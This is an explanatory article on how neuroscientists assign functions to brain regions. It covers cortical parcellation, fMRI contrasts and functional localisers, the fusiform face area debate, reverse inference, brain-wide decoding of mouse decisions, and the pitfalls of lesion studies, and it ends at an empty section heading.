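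Two sound criteria can give different borders, as they do in the cortex for touch and movement. Areas defined by their cells are long, narrow, parallel strips, each containing a map of the body. But the hand section of one strip is more often active together with the hand sections of neighbouring strips than with the foot section of its own. Grouping points by shared activity therefore produces a hand region that crosses several strips. Van Essen and Glasser keep the strips because they think each performs similar computations along its whole length, while other researchers treat the sections for different body parts as separate areas.

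This may explain some figures in *Parcellation of the primary cerebral cortices based on local connectivity profiles*. In the left hemisphere, subdivisions based on connections overlapped with those based on cells by about 79 per cent in the primary motor cortex and 82 per cent in the primary auditory cortex, but by only 54 to 59 per cent in the primary cortex for touch. In the touch cortex, the borders based on connections cut across the strips, dividing the cortex along its length.

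### The Human Connectome Project map

*A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex* (Glasser, Coalson and colleagues, 2016) combined the criteria, using scans of 210 healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study. The scans measured the thickness of the cortex, its myelin, activity during seven tasks and connectivity at rest, which also revealed some of the visual maps. Folds are an unreliable guide to where areas lie, so the team aligned the brains mainly by myelin and resting activity before averaging them.

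For each measure f, they calculated how steeply it changed at every point on the cortical surface:

steepness = √[(∂f/∂x)² + (∂f/∂y)²]

A sudden change then shows up as a ridge. Two neuroanatomists drew a border where ridges from at least two independent measures coincided, if the other hemisphere had a similar ridge and there was no sign of an artefact. An algorithm then adjusted the line. This produced 180 areas in each hemisphere, of which 83 matched areas that earlier researchers had described and 97 were new. Glasser and colleagues regard 180 as a minimum, since some areas probably contain several smaller ones.

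They tested the map on another 210 people. At 96 per cent of the borders, the areas on either side differed by more than one standard deviation in at least two kinds of measure. This confirms that neighbouring areas differ, but they would also differ if the measures changed gradually across the cortex, so the ridges are better evidence of real borders.

Some people's areas were in unusual places. Area 55b, which responds strongly to language, normally lies between two areas involved in eye movements. In the left hemisphere, 89 per cent of the first group had this arrangement. In 4 per cent, 55b lay higher up, and in 6 per cent the two eye areas met and split it in two. Stretching the average map cannot make it fit these brains, because stretching doesn't change which areas are neighbours.

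The team therefore trained a classifier, a program that learned the combination of measurements typical of each area and used it to label every point in a new person's cortex. It detected 96.6 per cent of the areas in the second group and correctly labelled the example cases in which 55b had shifted or split. Detecting an area is easier than finding its exact edge. Two maps of the same person from separate scanning sessions had a median overlap score of 0.72, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical maps. *Unrevealing Reliable Cortical Parcellation of Individual Brains*, which used a different method, reports near-perfect agreement between people at the centres of areas and notable variation around the borders.

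### Borders or gradients?

A property of the cortex may also change gradually along an axis, and then any border across it is arbitrary. In the mouse's primary motor cortex, *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex by MERFISH* describes a large class of neurons whose gene activity changes almost continuously with depth. A border in the tissue may also have no matching border in the activity. The part of the mouse cortex that serves the whiskers contains visible clusters of cells called barrels, one for each whisker. Sato, Gray and colleagues (2007), in *The Functional Microarchitecture of the Mouse Barrel Cortex*, found that the average response to different whiskers varied smoothly within and between barrels, although individual neurons recorded together could respond very differently.

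In 2016, Daniel Margulies and colleagues described gradients of resting connectivity in the human cortex. Van Essen and Glasser think that some of these gradients contain sharp borders between areas and that others are gradual changes within a single area.

Clustering algorithms cannot establish by themselves that cortex is divided into distinct areas. They group points with similar measurements, and *Parcellating connectivity in spatial maps* notes that the common methods require the researcher to choose the number of groups beforehand. Suppose some property rises steadily from 0 to 100 along a strip of cortex, and we ask for four groups. An algorithm that minimises the variation within groups will put borders at 25, 50 and 75. With k groups, each covers 1/k of the range, so only 1/k² of the original variance remains within them. Four groups therefore account for 1 − 1/16, or 94 per cent,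 of the variance. This looks like strong support for four areas, but the property has no steps, and five groups would account for 96 per cent with borders at 20, 40, 60 and 80.

Zhi, King and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance‐controlled boundary coefficient*, showed that even random maps do well on the usual tests. They divided the cortex at random into 162 patches. Two points in the same patch were 14.5 millimetres apart on average, compared with 25.5 millimetres for points in adjacent patches. Nearby points tend to respond alike wherever the borders are, so the random patches seemed to be coherent areas. Zhi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs of points the same distance apart:

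score = Σ wᵢ × (correlation within patchesᵢ − correlation across bordersᵢ)

Here i is a narrow range of distances, and the weight wᵢ is larger for ranges with many pairs of both kinds. Random borders score zero on average.

They then scored existing maps against the brain activity of 24 people who had performed a wide range of tasks. Maps based on resting activity averaged 0.077, the Glasser map scored 0.048, and three maps that follow the folds of the brain scored between −0.022 and 0.011. Activity therefore changes faster in some places than in others, rather than along a perfectly even slope, and resting scans can help find those places. But a map can score above zero without any sudden steps in activity. The test also gives higher scores to maps whose patches each respond uniformly, so a map that keeps the hand and foot sections of a motor area together loses points.

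### A map of mouse prefrontal cortex based on activity

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for planning and decisions. Marie Carlén's group at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm tested whether activity in this region follows the borders anatomists drew from its tissue (Le Merre, Heining and colleagues, 2026, *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity*). They recorded 24,248 neurons in awake mice, about half of them in the 11 standard subregions of the prefrontal cortex and the rest elsewhere in the brain.

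They began with activity in the three seconds before each of a series of tones, when nothing in particular was happening. For each neuron they measured how often it fired, whether long gaps between firings tended to follow other long gaps, and how bursty the firing was. Burstiness is

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap and σ its standard deviation. It is −1 for a neuron that fires like a metronome, about 0 for random firing, and close to 1 for a neuron that fires in tight bursts. The team used these measurements to sort the main class of neurons, probably excitatory ones, into eight types. From one block of the recording to the next, 57 per cent of the neurons kept their type, compared with 18 per cent expected by chance.

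Next they divided the subregions into 42 patches of about 200 neurons each, and grouped patches with a similar mix of types into modules. One module matched a traditional subregion, the infralimbic area. Others crossed the old borders or appeared in several separate places. Maps of how neurons responded to the tones did not follow the old borders either.

To study decisions, Le Merre and colleagues analysed 16,148 prefrontal neurons that the International Brain Laboratory had recorded in 29 mice. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water if it turned a wheel the correct way to bring the pattern to the centre. Only 105 neurons fired differently depending on the side where the pattern appeared, while 1,109 did so depending on which way the mouse was about to turn, and 2,868 depending on whether it received water or heard the noise that followed an error.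 The 1,109 choice neurons were concentrated in one continuous territory that covered all or part of five subregions.

Some of this activity followed the hierarchy of connections within the prefrontal cortex. Carlén explains in the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Researchers Map the Prefrontal Cortex in a New Way* that researchers work out a neuron's place in the hierarchy from the layer it is in and the layer its axon reaches. Neurons low in the hierarchy mostly relay information, and those higher up send feedback. Slow, regular firing and choice neurons were both more common in patches higher in the hierarchy. The correlation for choice neurons was 0.48, so the hierarchy accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation between patches in how common they were. Responses to reward and to tones showed no such relationship.

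When the team compared whole subregions instead of patches, the link between spontaneous firing and hierarchy disappeared. They interpret this as a sign that the old borders are in the wrong places, but with at most 11 subregions, the comparison could easily have missed a real link. They also expected the choice neurons to fire slowly and regularly, but these tended to fire fast. The choice neurons and the slow, regular neurons are in the same places but are mostly different cells.

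In Karolinska Institutet's *New brain maps challenge traditional descriptions of the brain* (2026), Carlén says that the findings "challenge the traditional way of defining brain regions", which seems fair for this part of the mouse brain. Nautilus goes further and reports that function there emerges from distributed networks and not from places, but the choice territory is a place, even though it has no name on the old map. The traditional subregions are not meaningless either, because they differed in their average mix of firing types. Activity also doesn't provide a single replacement for them, because no two activity maps matched closely overall.

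The study covers one part of the cortex in one species, and the mice did little more than hear tones and turn a wheel. About 95 per cent of the cortical neurons came from the deep layers, which mainly send output. The 42 patches lay inside the old borders, so they could not show exactly where a new border should go. But this placement should have favoured agreement with the old map, which makes the mismatch more convincing. A clustering algorithm produced the modules, with the number of groups set by hand. Changing the number of neuron types made little difference to the results, but this does not show whether the modules have sharp edges.

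### What a claim about "region R" refers to

Whether a brain region signals a mouse's choices depends partly on where its border is drawn. In the prelimbic area, one of the traditional subregions, the description fits the front part better than the rest. For the choice territory, it is true by construction, because the researchers found that territory by looking for choice neurons. The claim then counts as evidence only if it holds in data that weren't used to draw the border, which is why Glasser and colleagues kept a second group of people for testing.

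An area's name does not specify its exact border either. Researchers outline Broca's area in several ways. Brodmann's area 18 and V2 roughly coincide in humans, but in macaques area 18 is much wider, so a result about area 18 in a monkey may not be about V2. Researchers who assign a function to a region should say which map and criterion they used, and check whether the result holds with a different choice. It often will if the effect is at the centre of an area, where maps of different people's brains agree best. Near an edge, moving the border by a few millimetres can assign the same neurons to another area.

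When the criteria still disagree, the function in question can help decide between them. The relevant part for sensing touch on the skin is a strip of cortex that represents the whole body, while for using the hand it is the hand sections of several strips. Van Essen and Glasser warn against concluding from such cases that the cortex has separate anatomical and functional maps, since what an area does depends on its local circuits and its connections.

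## Inferring function from recorded activity

"Region R does F" can mean four things, and the easiest to test is that R is active during F. Researchers mostly test this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in humans, and often by recording single neurons in animals. It is much harder to tell from such recordings what R contributes to F.

### What fMRI measures

An fMRI scanner detects neural firing only indirectly, by tracking oxygen in the blood. When neurons in one place become more active, the vessels around them deliver more oxygenated blood than the cells use. Oxygen changes the magnetic properties of blood, so the signal from that place rises slightly. The rise peaks about five seconds after the neurons fire, and events that follow each other closely blur together. A typical scan also averages the signal within blocks called voxels, which are about 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres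 and each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons.

Because the whole brain is active all the time, researchers look for differences between conditions. Suppose a volunteer looks at faces for 24 seconds, rests, looks at objects for 24 seconds, and repeats this several times. For each voxel, a regression finds the values of b that best fit the signal over time:

signal = baseline + b₁ × faces + b₂ × objects + noise

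Here "faces" and "objects" stand for the rise and fall in blood oxygen we would expect from a voxel that reacted only to that kind of picture. Researchers call the difference b₁ − b₂ a contrast. They divide it by its standard error and colour every voxel where the result passes a threshold. In a scan with 50,000 voxels, about 50 would pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance, so researchers need to correct for the number of tests. An uncoloured voxel may have been equally active in both conditions.

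The map also depends heavily on the control condition. In *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997) showed people faces mixed in with either everyday objects or meaningless images that depicted no object. Faces among meaningless images activated large areas of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, on both sides. Faces among objects activated only a small patch on the right. Flowers also activated both sides when shown among meaningless images, but produced no activation among objects. Most of the activation produced by faces among meaningless images was therefore not specific to faces.

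Subtraction also assumes that seeing a face adds one process to those involved in seeing an object and leaves the others unchanged. If faces hold people's attention better than chairs do, the map will include the effects of attention.

### How a functional localiser works

Once a functional localiser has outlined a region in one person, researchers can study that region with other tests. For a face area, the steps are:

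1. Scan the person for a few minutes while they look at blocks of faces and blocks of objects.
2. Calculate the contrast between faces and objects at every voxel.
3. Outline the cluster of voxels that pass the threshold in the part of the brain where earlier studies found a face area.
4. Collect separate data from the same person under the conditions of interest, such as faces, houses and hands.
5. Average the response to each condition over all the voxels inside the outline.
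6. Do the same with other people, each with their own outline, and test whether the differences between conditions are consistent.

Individual outlines matter because the same area lies in different places in different brains. In *Tracking Components of Bilingual Language Control in Speech Production*, Wolna, Szewczyk and colleagues (2024) point out that the positions of the language network and the multiple-demand network, which responds to many kinds of difficult task, vary greatly between people, but the two are clearly separate within each person. Averaging across people can make them seem to overlap. Averaging within each person's outline also reduces the number of statistical tests from tens of thousands to a handful. Researchers still dispute what the language localiser picks out.

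The data for step 4 must be separate because the outline partly follows noise. Suppose 1,000 voxels have no real preference for faces, but noise in the scan gives each a measured preference drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we keep the top 5 per cent, the 50 chosen voxels will show an average preference of about 2.06 standard deviations. In a second scan, their average would be close to zero. Researchers who reported the first average would wrongly conclude that they had found a face area.

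### The fusiform face area

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, used this method to test whether part of the cortex specialises in faces. In 12 of 15 people, they found an area in the fusiform gyrus that responded more to faces than to assorted common objects. They then tested other explanations for this preference. In five people, the area responded more to two-tone pictures of faces than to scrambled versions, and more to faces than to houses. In another five, it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, even when people had to spot repeated pictures, which required attention to both faces and hands.

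Each comparison tests a different alternative explanation. If the area responded to any human body part, hands should have activated it as strongly as faces. If it responded whenever people looked at many examples of one category, houses should have activated it as strongly too. In *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led* (2017), Kanwisher attributes the paper's influence more to its method than to its findings.

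*The Fusiform Face Area*, a review by Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), describes further tests that hold the image nearly or exactly constant. The area responds almost twice as strongly to an upright two-tone face as to the same picture turned upside down, which makes the face hard to see. Some pictures can look like either a vase or two faces, and the area responds more strongly when people see faces, although the image is the same. Simple visual features cannot easily explain these differences. In another experiment, people judged whether two faces or two houses were identical, and the researchers adjusted the pictures until both tasks were equally difficult. Faces still produced about three times the response that houses did.

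Recording directly from neurons in monkeys avoids the problems of measuring blood. Kanwisher and Yovel describe how Doris Tsao and colleagues used fMRI to find face-selective patches in macaques, then put electrodes into them. Of the 320 neurons in two animals that responded to pictures, 97 per cent responded selectively to faces over bodies, fruit, gadgets, hands and scrambled images. Some untested object might still excite these cells more than a face does, so a different group tested individual cells in monkeys with over 1,000 natural images. For some cells, the 70 most effective images all contained faces, and the best image without a face produced less than a fifth of the strongest response.

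The monkey patches may not correspond exactly to the human face area, but they show that a preference measured from blood signals can reflect a real concentration of selective neurons. The human area may also be more selective than ordinary scans suggest. Kanwisher's group used voxels about a ninth of the usual volume and could separate the face area from a neighbouring area that responds to bodies. Larger voxels had mixed signals from the two areas, which made the face area seem to respond to headless bodies.

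There is also some causal evidence from patients who had electrodes on the surface of the brain as part of their treatment for epilepsy. Stimulating face-selective sites on the underside of the temporal lobe could leave these patients briefly unable to identify faces. This supports the claim that the sites are necessary for recognising faces, which recorded activity alone could not establish, but it does not show what the sites compute.

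### Faces or expertise?

Isabel Gauthier, Michael Tarr and colleagues have argued that the area distinguishes between similar things that share a basic layout, whether or not they are faces, once someone has had enough practice with them. On their account, faces activate it most because almost everyone is an expert on faces. The two accounts make the same predictions about ordinary people looking at ordinary pictures, but different predictions about people who are experts on something else.

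In one experiment, the right fusiform face area responded more to cars in car experts and more to birds in bird experts. Kanwisher and Yovel were unconvinced, partly because by 2006 one study had replicated the result, another had found only a marginal trend, and a third had found nothing. Even when the effect appeared, the area responded at least twice as strongly to faces. Three studies trained people for many hours to tell apart new kinds of object that looked nothing like faces or bodies. The response in the face area did not rise significantly, although it did in a nearby area that responds to shape. Kanwisher and Yovel suspected that experts pay more attention to the things they love. In support, they noted that the effect was often larger outside the face area, and that it correlated with skill only when people were judging where the pictures were, not which car or bird they showed.

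Two later studies addressed some of these objections. One worry was that the extra response came from tissue next to the face area. McGugin, Gatenby and colleagues (2012), in *High-resolution imaging of expertise reveals reliable object selectivity*, scanned with smaller voxels and found that the face area's own response to objects was still related to people's skill. Burns, Arnold and Bukach (2019), in *P-curving the fusiform face area*, examined whether selective publication or analysis could have produced the published results. Significant p-values should mostly lie well below 0.05 if an effect is real, but they tend to bunch just under 0.05 if researchers kept trying analyses until one was significant. Burns and colleagues concluded that neither selective publication nor selective analysis had produced the expertise effects.

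So the area probably responds more to cars in people who know cars. But a p-curve cannot distinguish expertise from attention, because extra attention would also produce a real, repeatable effect. The result also doesn't show that expertise explains the much larger response to faces.

The disagreement may also concern two areas that share a name, in which case a description that fits one need not fit the other. According to *Ultra-high resolution imaging of laminar thickness in face-selective cortex in autism*, data from 1,053 people support dividing the fusiform face area into a rear part (FFA1) and a front part (FFA2), which differ in structure, connections and responses. Studies have linked expertise more specifically to FFA2.

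Infants have had little practice at recognising faces, so their responses could help settle the matter. Jiménez-Sánchez, Thye and Richardson (2026), in *Fusiform face area development correlates with development in higher-order social brain regions*, write that the area responds preferentially to faces within the first months of life, but the control condition is again a problem. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes scans of infant macaques in which the cortex responded more to films of faces than to films of scenes, but did not respond more to faces than to objects until later. The early difference could come from motion in the films. A preference for faces over scenes in a human baby is therefore weak evidence that the area starts out specialised for faces.

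### Information outside the preferred region

All these experiments average the response over the whole area. In 2001 Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, instead examined the pattern of strong and weak responses across voxels. Six people viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images. The team split each person's scans into even and odd runs, then checked whether the pattern for a category in one half resembled the pattern for the same category in the other half more than it resembled the pattern for a different category. For chairs and shoes, for example, a comparison was correct if

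r(chairs even, chairs odd) > r(chairs even, shoes odd)

where r is the correlation across voxels. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the patterns gave 96 per cent. When the team removed all the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories, accuracy fell only to 94 per cent. They also tried using only the voxels that responded most to faces. Accuracy was 83 per cent, and better than chance for every category but shoes. Haxby and colleagues concluded that the cortex on the underside of the temporal lobe represents objects in patterns that are widely distributed and overlap, and that weak responses are part of the code.

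Some of the 83 per cent accuracy comes from comparisons between faces and other categories, which should be easy to make using activity in a face area. Haxby and colleagues also chose their voxels using all the runs, which makes the two halves of the data look slightly more alike than they are. The first result is more robust, because accuracy was still 92 per cent after they removed both the voxels that responded most to each category and the neighbouring voxels. It shows that seeing a house or a face changes activity well outside the region that responds to it most.

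Kanwisher and Yovel accept that such information may exist elsewhere but doubt that the face area helps to represent other objects. They cite two studies, one in humans and one in monkeys, in which activity patterns within face-selective patches did not distinguish between kinds of object. The cells in Tsao's recordings hardly responded to other objects, so weak responses in a human scan might come from neighbouring tissue. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but apparently have no trouble recognising objects.

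The human study that contradicts Haxby's result may be weak evidence on its own. Cowell and Cottrell trained a computational model on photographs from an earlier fMRI study, analysed the activity of its object-encoding layer as if it were brain activity, and got results consistent with both sides. Since a single system can produce both sets of results, neither set shows which kind of code the brain uses. The monkey cells are the best evidence against a distributed code within the face patches, but they aren't evidence against one in the rest of the cortex.

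### Reverse inference

So far the reasoning has run from a known task to an active region. Researchers often reason in the other direction too, for instance that people must have been imagining faces because their fusiform face area was active. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack used Bayes' rule to analyse this "reverse inference". Let M be the mental process and A activation of the region. Then

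P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) ÷ [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

Suppose we think beforehand that a task is as likely as not to involve the process, so P(M) is 0.5. If the region is active in 70 per cent of studies that use the process and 40 per cent of those that do not, the probability that the process took place is

(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.64

Seeing the activation raises the probability that the process was engaged from 50 to 64 per cent. Had the region been active in only 5 per cent of the other studies, the probability would have risen to 93 per cent. The inference therefore depends mainly on how rarely the region is active without the process. Researchers who repeat a task and see the same activation each time learn about P(A | M), but not about how often the region is active without the process.

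The result also depends on the prior probability. With the original 70 and 40 per cent but a prior of 10 per cent, the result is only 16 per cent. All these percentages depend on which studies someone counts, how they label the mental process, and how large the region is, since a large region will contain some activation in almost any study.

A localiser can make the inference safer by replacing a broad anatomical label with a region that researchers have tested in the same person. Wolna and colleagues used this method to study why bilingual people find their native language harder just after using their second one. Researchers had interpreted activity in earlier scans according to the supposed function of each active region, such as suppressing interference or controlling speech movements. Wolna's team ran five localisers on 41 Polish speakers who also knew English. The extra activity appeared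 in the multiple-demand network but not in the language network, and they found no evidence of extra difficulty in finding words or pronouncing them. This rules out some explanations, but the multiple-demand network responds to so many tasks that researchers can infer little from its activity beyond effort or control.

### Decoding decisions across the mouse brain

Haxby's comparison of patterns is a simple form of decoding, which means using an animal's brain activity to predict what it saw or did. Usually a program learns the relationship from some of the data and then makes predictions for the rest. In *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004) did this with an artificial neural network, which labelled 83 per cent of new patterns correctly.

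In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), Angelaki, Benson and colleagues in the International Brain Laboratory applied decoding to almost the entire mouse brain. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice to centre a pattern on a screen by turning a wheel, the same task that Le Merre and colleagues analysed. They inserted 699 Neuropixels probes, thin needles with many recording sites, and recorded from 75,708 well-isolated neurons. The main analysis covers 201 regions with enough neurons to compare.

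The team analysed each region in four ways. The decoder predicted each variable from the activity of a region's neurons. A stricter test compared each neuron's activity between trials that differed only in one variable, such as the mouse's choice. A third analysis pooled a region's neurons from all the mice and measured how far apart their average activity was in the two kinds of trial, again controlling for the other variables. The team also modelled each neuron's firing as a sum of responses to task events, but this analysis gave only effect sizes, without significance tests. For the other three, the table gives the number of regions, out of 201, with a significant result.

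| Variable | Time analysed | Decoding | Single neurons | Pooled neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | First 100 milliseconds after it appeared | 40 | 19 | 104 |
| Choice | Last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved | 172 | 120 | 115 |
| Feedback (water or a burst of noise) | First 200 milliseconds after it began | 198 | 193 | 200 |

The stricter test is needed because the variables are correlated. Trained mice chose correctly on about 81 per cent of trials. If a region's activity perfectly matched the mouse's choice and carried no other information about the pattern, a decoder could predict the pattern's side from that activity about 81 per cent of the time. The pattern also tended to appear on the same side for dozens of trials in a row, so a decoder could also predict its side better than chance from a region that reflected only the mouse's expectations.

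But a region that fails the stricter test may still carry the signal, because single neurons are noisy and the test can miss a weak signal that many neurons share. Pooling neurons reduces the noise, which probably helps explain why that analysis found a signal for the side of the pattern in 104 regions. The number of regions said to represent a stimulus therefore depends partly on the method.

Neurons throughout the brain seem to respond to feedback, but mice also lick when they get water, which makes these responses hard to interpret. During rewards, many areas shared a rhythm of about 10 cycles a second that was closely tied to licking and absent after errors. Angelaki and colleagues could not separate the value of the reward from the movements needed to drink it, and they think movement may be the larger influence. The water valve also clicked, and errors triggered a burst of noise, so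 these sounds probably account for the early responses in auditory areas. To separate these causes, researchers could record mice that lick the same amount when they are no longer thirsty, or stimulate the brain's dopamine system without giving the mice anything to drink.

Activity related to other movements is almost as widespread. The team could decode the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 regions, and in most regions the activity of over half the neurons correlated with movements of the nose, paws, pupils or tongue. The right chance level is hard to determine because the wheel speeds up and slows down in much the same way each time, so a decoder could partly predict wheel movements taken from a different session. The team subtracted this false success from their results.

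The choice signals are harder to dismiss, because the team measured them before the wheel moved and controlled for the pattern's side in the single-neuron tests. They could still reflect preparation for a movement as much as the decision itself. Only about 4 per cent of neurons responded to choice, with the largest shares in the thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and weaker signals in much of the cortex.

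Responses to the side of the pattern were even more localised, occurring in 0.5 per cent of neurons. The signal reached the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after 42, then other visual areas. Activity in the midbrain and hindbrain built up later, at about 100 to 120 milliseconds. Even in the visual cortex, no more than about 10 per cent of neurons passed the test, perhaps because many respond to parts of the visual field where the pattern never appeared.

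The McGovern Institute's *International neuroscience collaboration unveils comprehensive cellular-resolution map of brain activity* concludes that decision-making is distributed across many regions. This is right if it means that signals related to decisions are widespread. Angelaki and colleagues go further and argue that the results rule out any model in which a limited set of systems produces the behaviour. The recordings cannot show this, because the map would look much the same if a few regions made the choice and sent copies of it to the rest of the brain.

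### Information the brain may not use

Decoding shows that information is available to the researcher. In vision, it cannot show by itself where the brain does the work, because everything we see passes through the retina first. Let X be the identity of a face, R the activity of the retina and C the later activity of the cortex. If C depends on X only through R, then

I(X; C) ≤ I(X; R)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. The cortex can never have more information about the picture than the retina did. With a good enough decoder and enough data, we could identify faces from the retina, but nobody thinks that the retina recognises them.

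The cortex puts the information into a more usable form. Many researchers therefore use only simple decoders, such as a weighted sum of activity, because a neuron receiving these signals could compute something similar. The mouse study used a decoder of this kind for each region. But showing that a neuron could use the signal doesn't show that any neuron does, just as the lamp above the lift door carries information although nothing in the lift depends on it.

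Failing to decode something is also weak evidence that it is absent. The probe may have missed the right neurons, or the information may be in a form that a simple decoder cannot read.

One way to look for signs that the brain uses a region's activity is to compare that activity when people succeed and fail at the same task. Kanwisher and Yovel describe an experiment in which the fusiform face area responded more strongly when people recognised a famous face than when they failed to recognise the same person. Its response did not predict success with cars or guitars. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2012), in *The Fusiform Face Area Is Engaged in Holistic, Not Parts-Based, Representation*, compared patterns in the area with how well people could tell apart features such as noses, with or without a normal face around them. They concluded that the area represents faces as wholes. Such results link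 activity to performance, but a region's activity could also track success because it receives signals from other regions that did the task.

Ila Fiete, who worked on the mouse map, also asks in the McGovern Institute's account whether an area generates its signal or only reflects one from elsewhere. Angelaki and colleagues cite earlier studies of regions whose activity seemed to track the evidence for a decision. Silencing some of these regions hardly changed the animals' behaviour. They may have held a copy of the signal that wasn't needed for the decision, or other regions may have taken over. Recordings made while all the regions are working cannot distinguish these possibilities.

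## Inferring function from damage and stimulation

Researchers test whether a region is necessary for a function by studying people and animals in which that region has stopped working. Broca did this for speech, and strokes, accidents and operations still provide most of the human cases. Surgeons can also pass a small current into a patient's brain and see what it produces or interrupts. These methods test causes more directly than recording brain activity does, but it is still easy to attribute a function to the wrong region.

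### Single and double dissociations

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died, could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. The psychologist Brenda Milner found that he could still repeat a short string of digits, and his intelligence scores did not fall. This is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one task and spares another.

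A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder. If remembering something for an hour takes more of a general memory system than remembering it for ten seconds, damage to that system would harm long-term memory first. The case of K.F. makes this explanation unlikely. After an injury to the left side of his brain, K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits, yet Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington reported in 1970 that he learned lists of words normally. Together, the two patients' cases form a double dissociation.

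Suppose both tasks did depend on a single resource r, and that having more of it never lowered anyone's score. Let L(r) be the score for long-term memory and S(r) the score for short-term memory. H.M. did worse than K.F. on the long-term task, so

L(r of H.M.) < L(r of K.F.), which requires r of H.M. < r of K.F.

If both tasks depended on a single resource, H.M. could not score higher than K.F. on the short-term task. But H.M. scored much higher, so one resource cannot explain both patients, however difficult the tasks are.

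The conclusion that the brain forms lasting memories in the tissue H.M. lost depends on further assumptions. The two men's brains must have been organised alike before the damage, and the remaining tissue must have kept working as before. The results must also not be due to chance. Anyone who gives unreliable tests to hundreds of patients and reports the two most lopsided results will see an apparent double dissociation even if there is no real one.

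Finally, the researcher must describe both the function and the damage correctly. Over three days, H.M. got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he did not remember the earlier sessions, so "long-term memory" was too broad a name for what he had lost. Scans in the 1990s showed that the rear of his hippocampus remained, and that Scoville had also removed the amygdala and much of the cortex next to the hippocampus. Researchers therefore cannot assign the function to the hippocampus from his case alone.

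Even a sound double dissociation does not prove that each task has its own module. David Plaut and Shallice trained an artificial neural network to produce the meanings of written words, then damaged it in different places. Damage to the connections leading from spelling to meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the units that refined the network's first estimate of a meaning impaired concrete words more. Nothing in the network was reserved for either kind of word. Concrete words had more features in their meanings, so they relied more on the refinement. The double dissociation correctly showed that the two parts had different roles, but it would have been wrong to label them "abstract words" and "concrete words".

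### When damage misleads

Most lesion studies now combine many patients. In lesion-symptom mapping, researchers trace each patient's damage onto a standard brain. At every voxel, they compare the test scores of patients with and without damage there.

This would work well if damage occurred in random places. But strokes follow the blood supply, most commonly that of the middle cerebral artery, and the slow-growing tumours called low-grade gliomas favour a few sites such as the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the temporal and frontal lobes. Nave, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond one-to-one mappings*, point out that damage therefore tends to cover several neighbouring structures at once. Suppose a function depends only on region A, and that region B lies next to it and shares its artery. A hospital might see these 100 patients:

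| Damage | Patients | Impaired |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 40 |
| A only | 5 | 5 |
| B only | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |

Of the 45 patients with damage to B, 40 (89 per cent) are impaired, compared with only 5 of the 55 (9 per cent) without it. B looks nearly as important as A, although it does nothing for the task. Increasing the sample to a thousand patients in the same proportions would not make this false result less likely, but it would make it more statistically significant.

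Multivariate methods analyse damage to all the regions together, so they can make use of the few patients with damage to only one region. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* compared both kinds of method on models in which the right answer was known. Methods that test each place separately wrongly implicated several areas even when only one mattered, and correcting for lesion size did not prevent this. The multivariate methods did considerably better. According to *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, lenient statistical settings are more likely to find the true location, but they also mark many irrelevant voxels.

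Mapping can also miss regions that matter. *Stable multivariate lesion symptom mapping* describes two ways. If two regions work in sequence, damage to either causes the symptom, so many patients have the symptom even though the first region is intact. If either region can do the job alone (degeneracy), many patients have damage to one of them and no symptom. In both cases, comparing patients with and without damage to each region produces many apparent counterexamples.

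Lesions can also mislead by cutting axons that merely pass through the site. After researchers removed the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, by suction, monkeys were slow to change their choice when the reward moved from one object to another. For decades researchers took this as evidence that the area was necessary for such flexibility. In 2013 Peter Rudebeck and colleagues destroyed the area with a toxin that kills cell bodies but spares passing axons, and their monkeys switched normally. The earlier deficit probably came from cutting fibres that connected other regions.

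Researchers cannot choose such a clean lesion in a human patient, and cutting fibres may do more lasting harm than removing cortex. Nave and colleagues cite glioma studies in which damage to the cortex sometimes had no visible effect, while damage to fibre tracts predicted lasting deficits. In their own study, they tested 252 people before and three months after glioma removal, and linked changes in 19 test scores to the cortex and tracts each person had lost. Some scores were linked to one structure, and others to several tracts, such as the score for naming as many words as possible in a short time. These links are correlations. The surgeons also stopped cutting wherever stimulation disrupted speech, movement or thought, so patients kept much of the tissue they most needed, and the study cannot show what losing it would have done.

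Damage also disturbs regions that are physically intact. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow called this diaschisis in 1914. After a large stroke in one cerebral hemisphere, blood flow often drops in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which has lost much of its input. A symptom may then come from the distant region and fade as that region recovers. Compensation can instead make a region that normally performs a task appear unnecessary, because other parts of the brain may take over the task within weeks, or during the years in which a glioma grows.

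### Sudden silencing and lasting lesions

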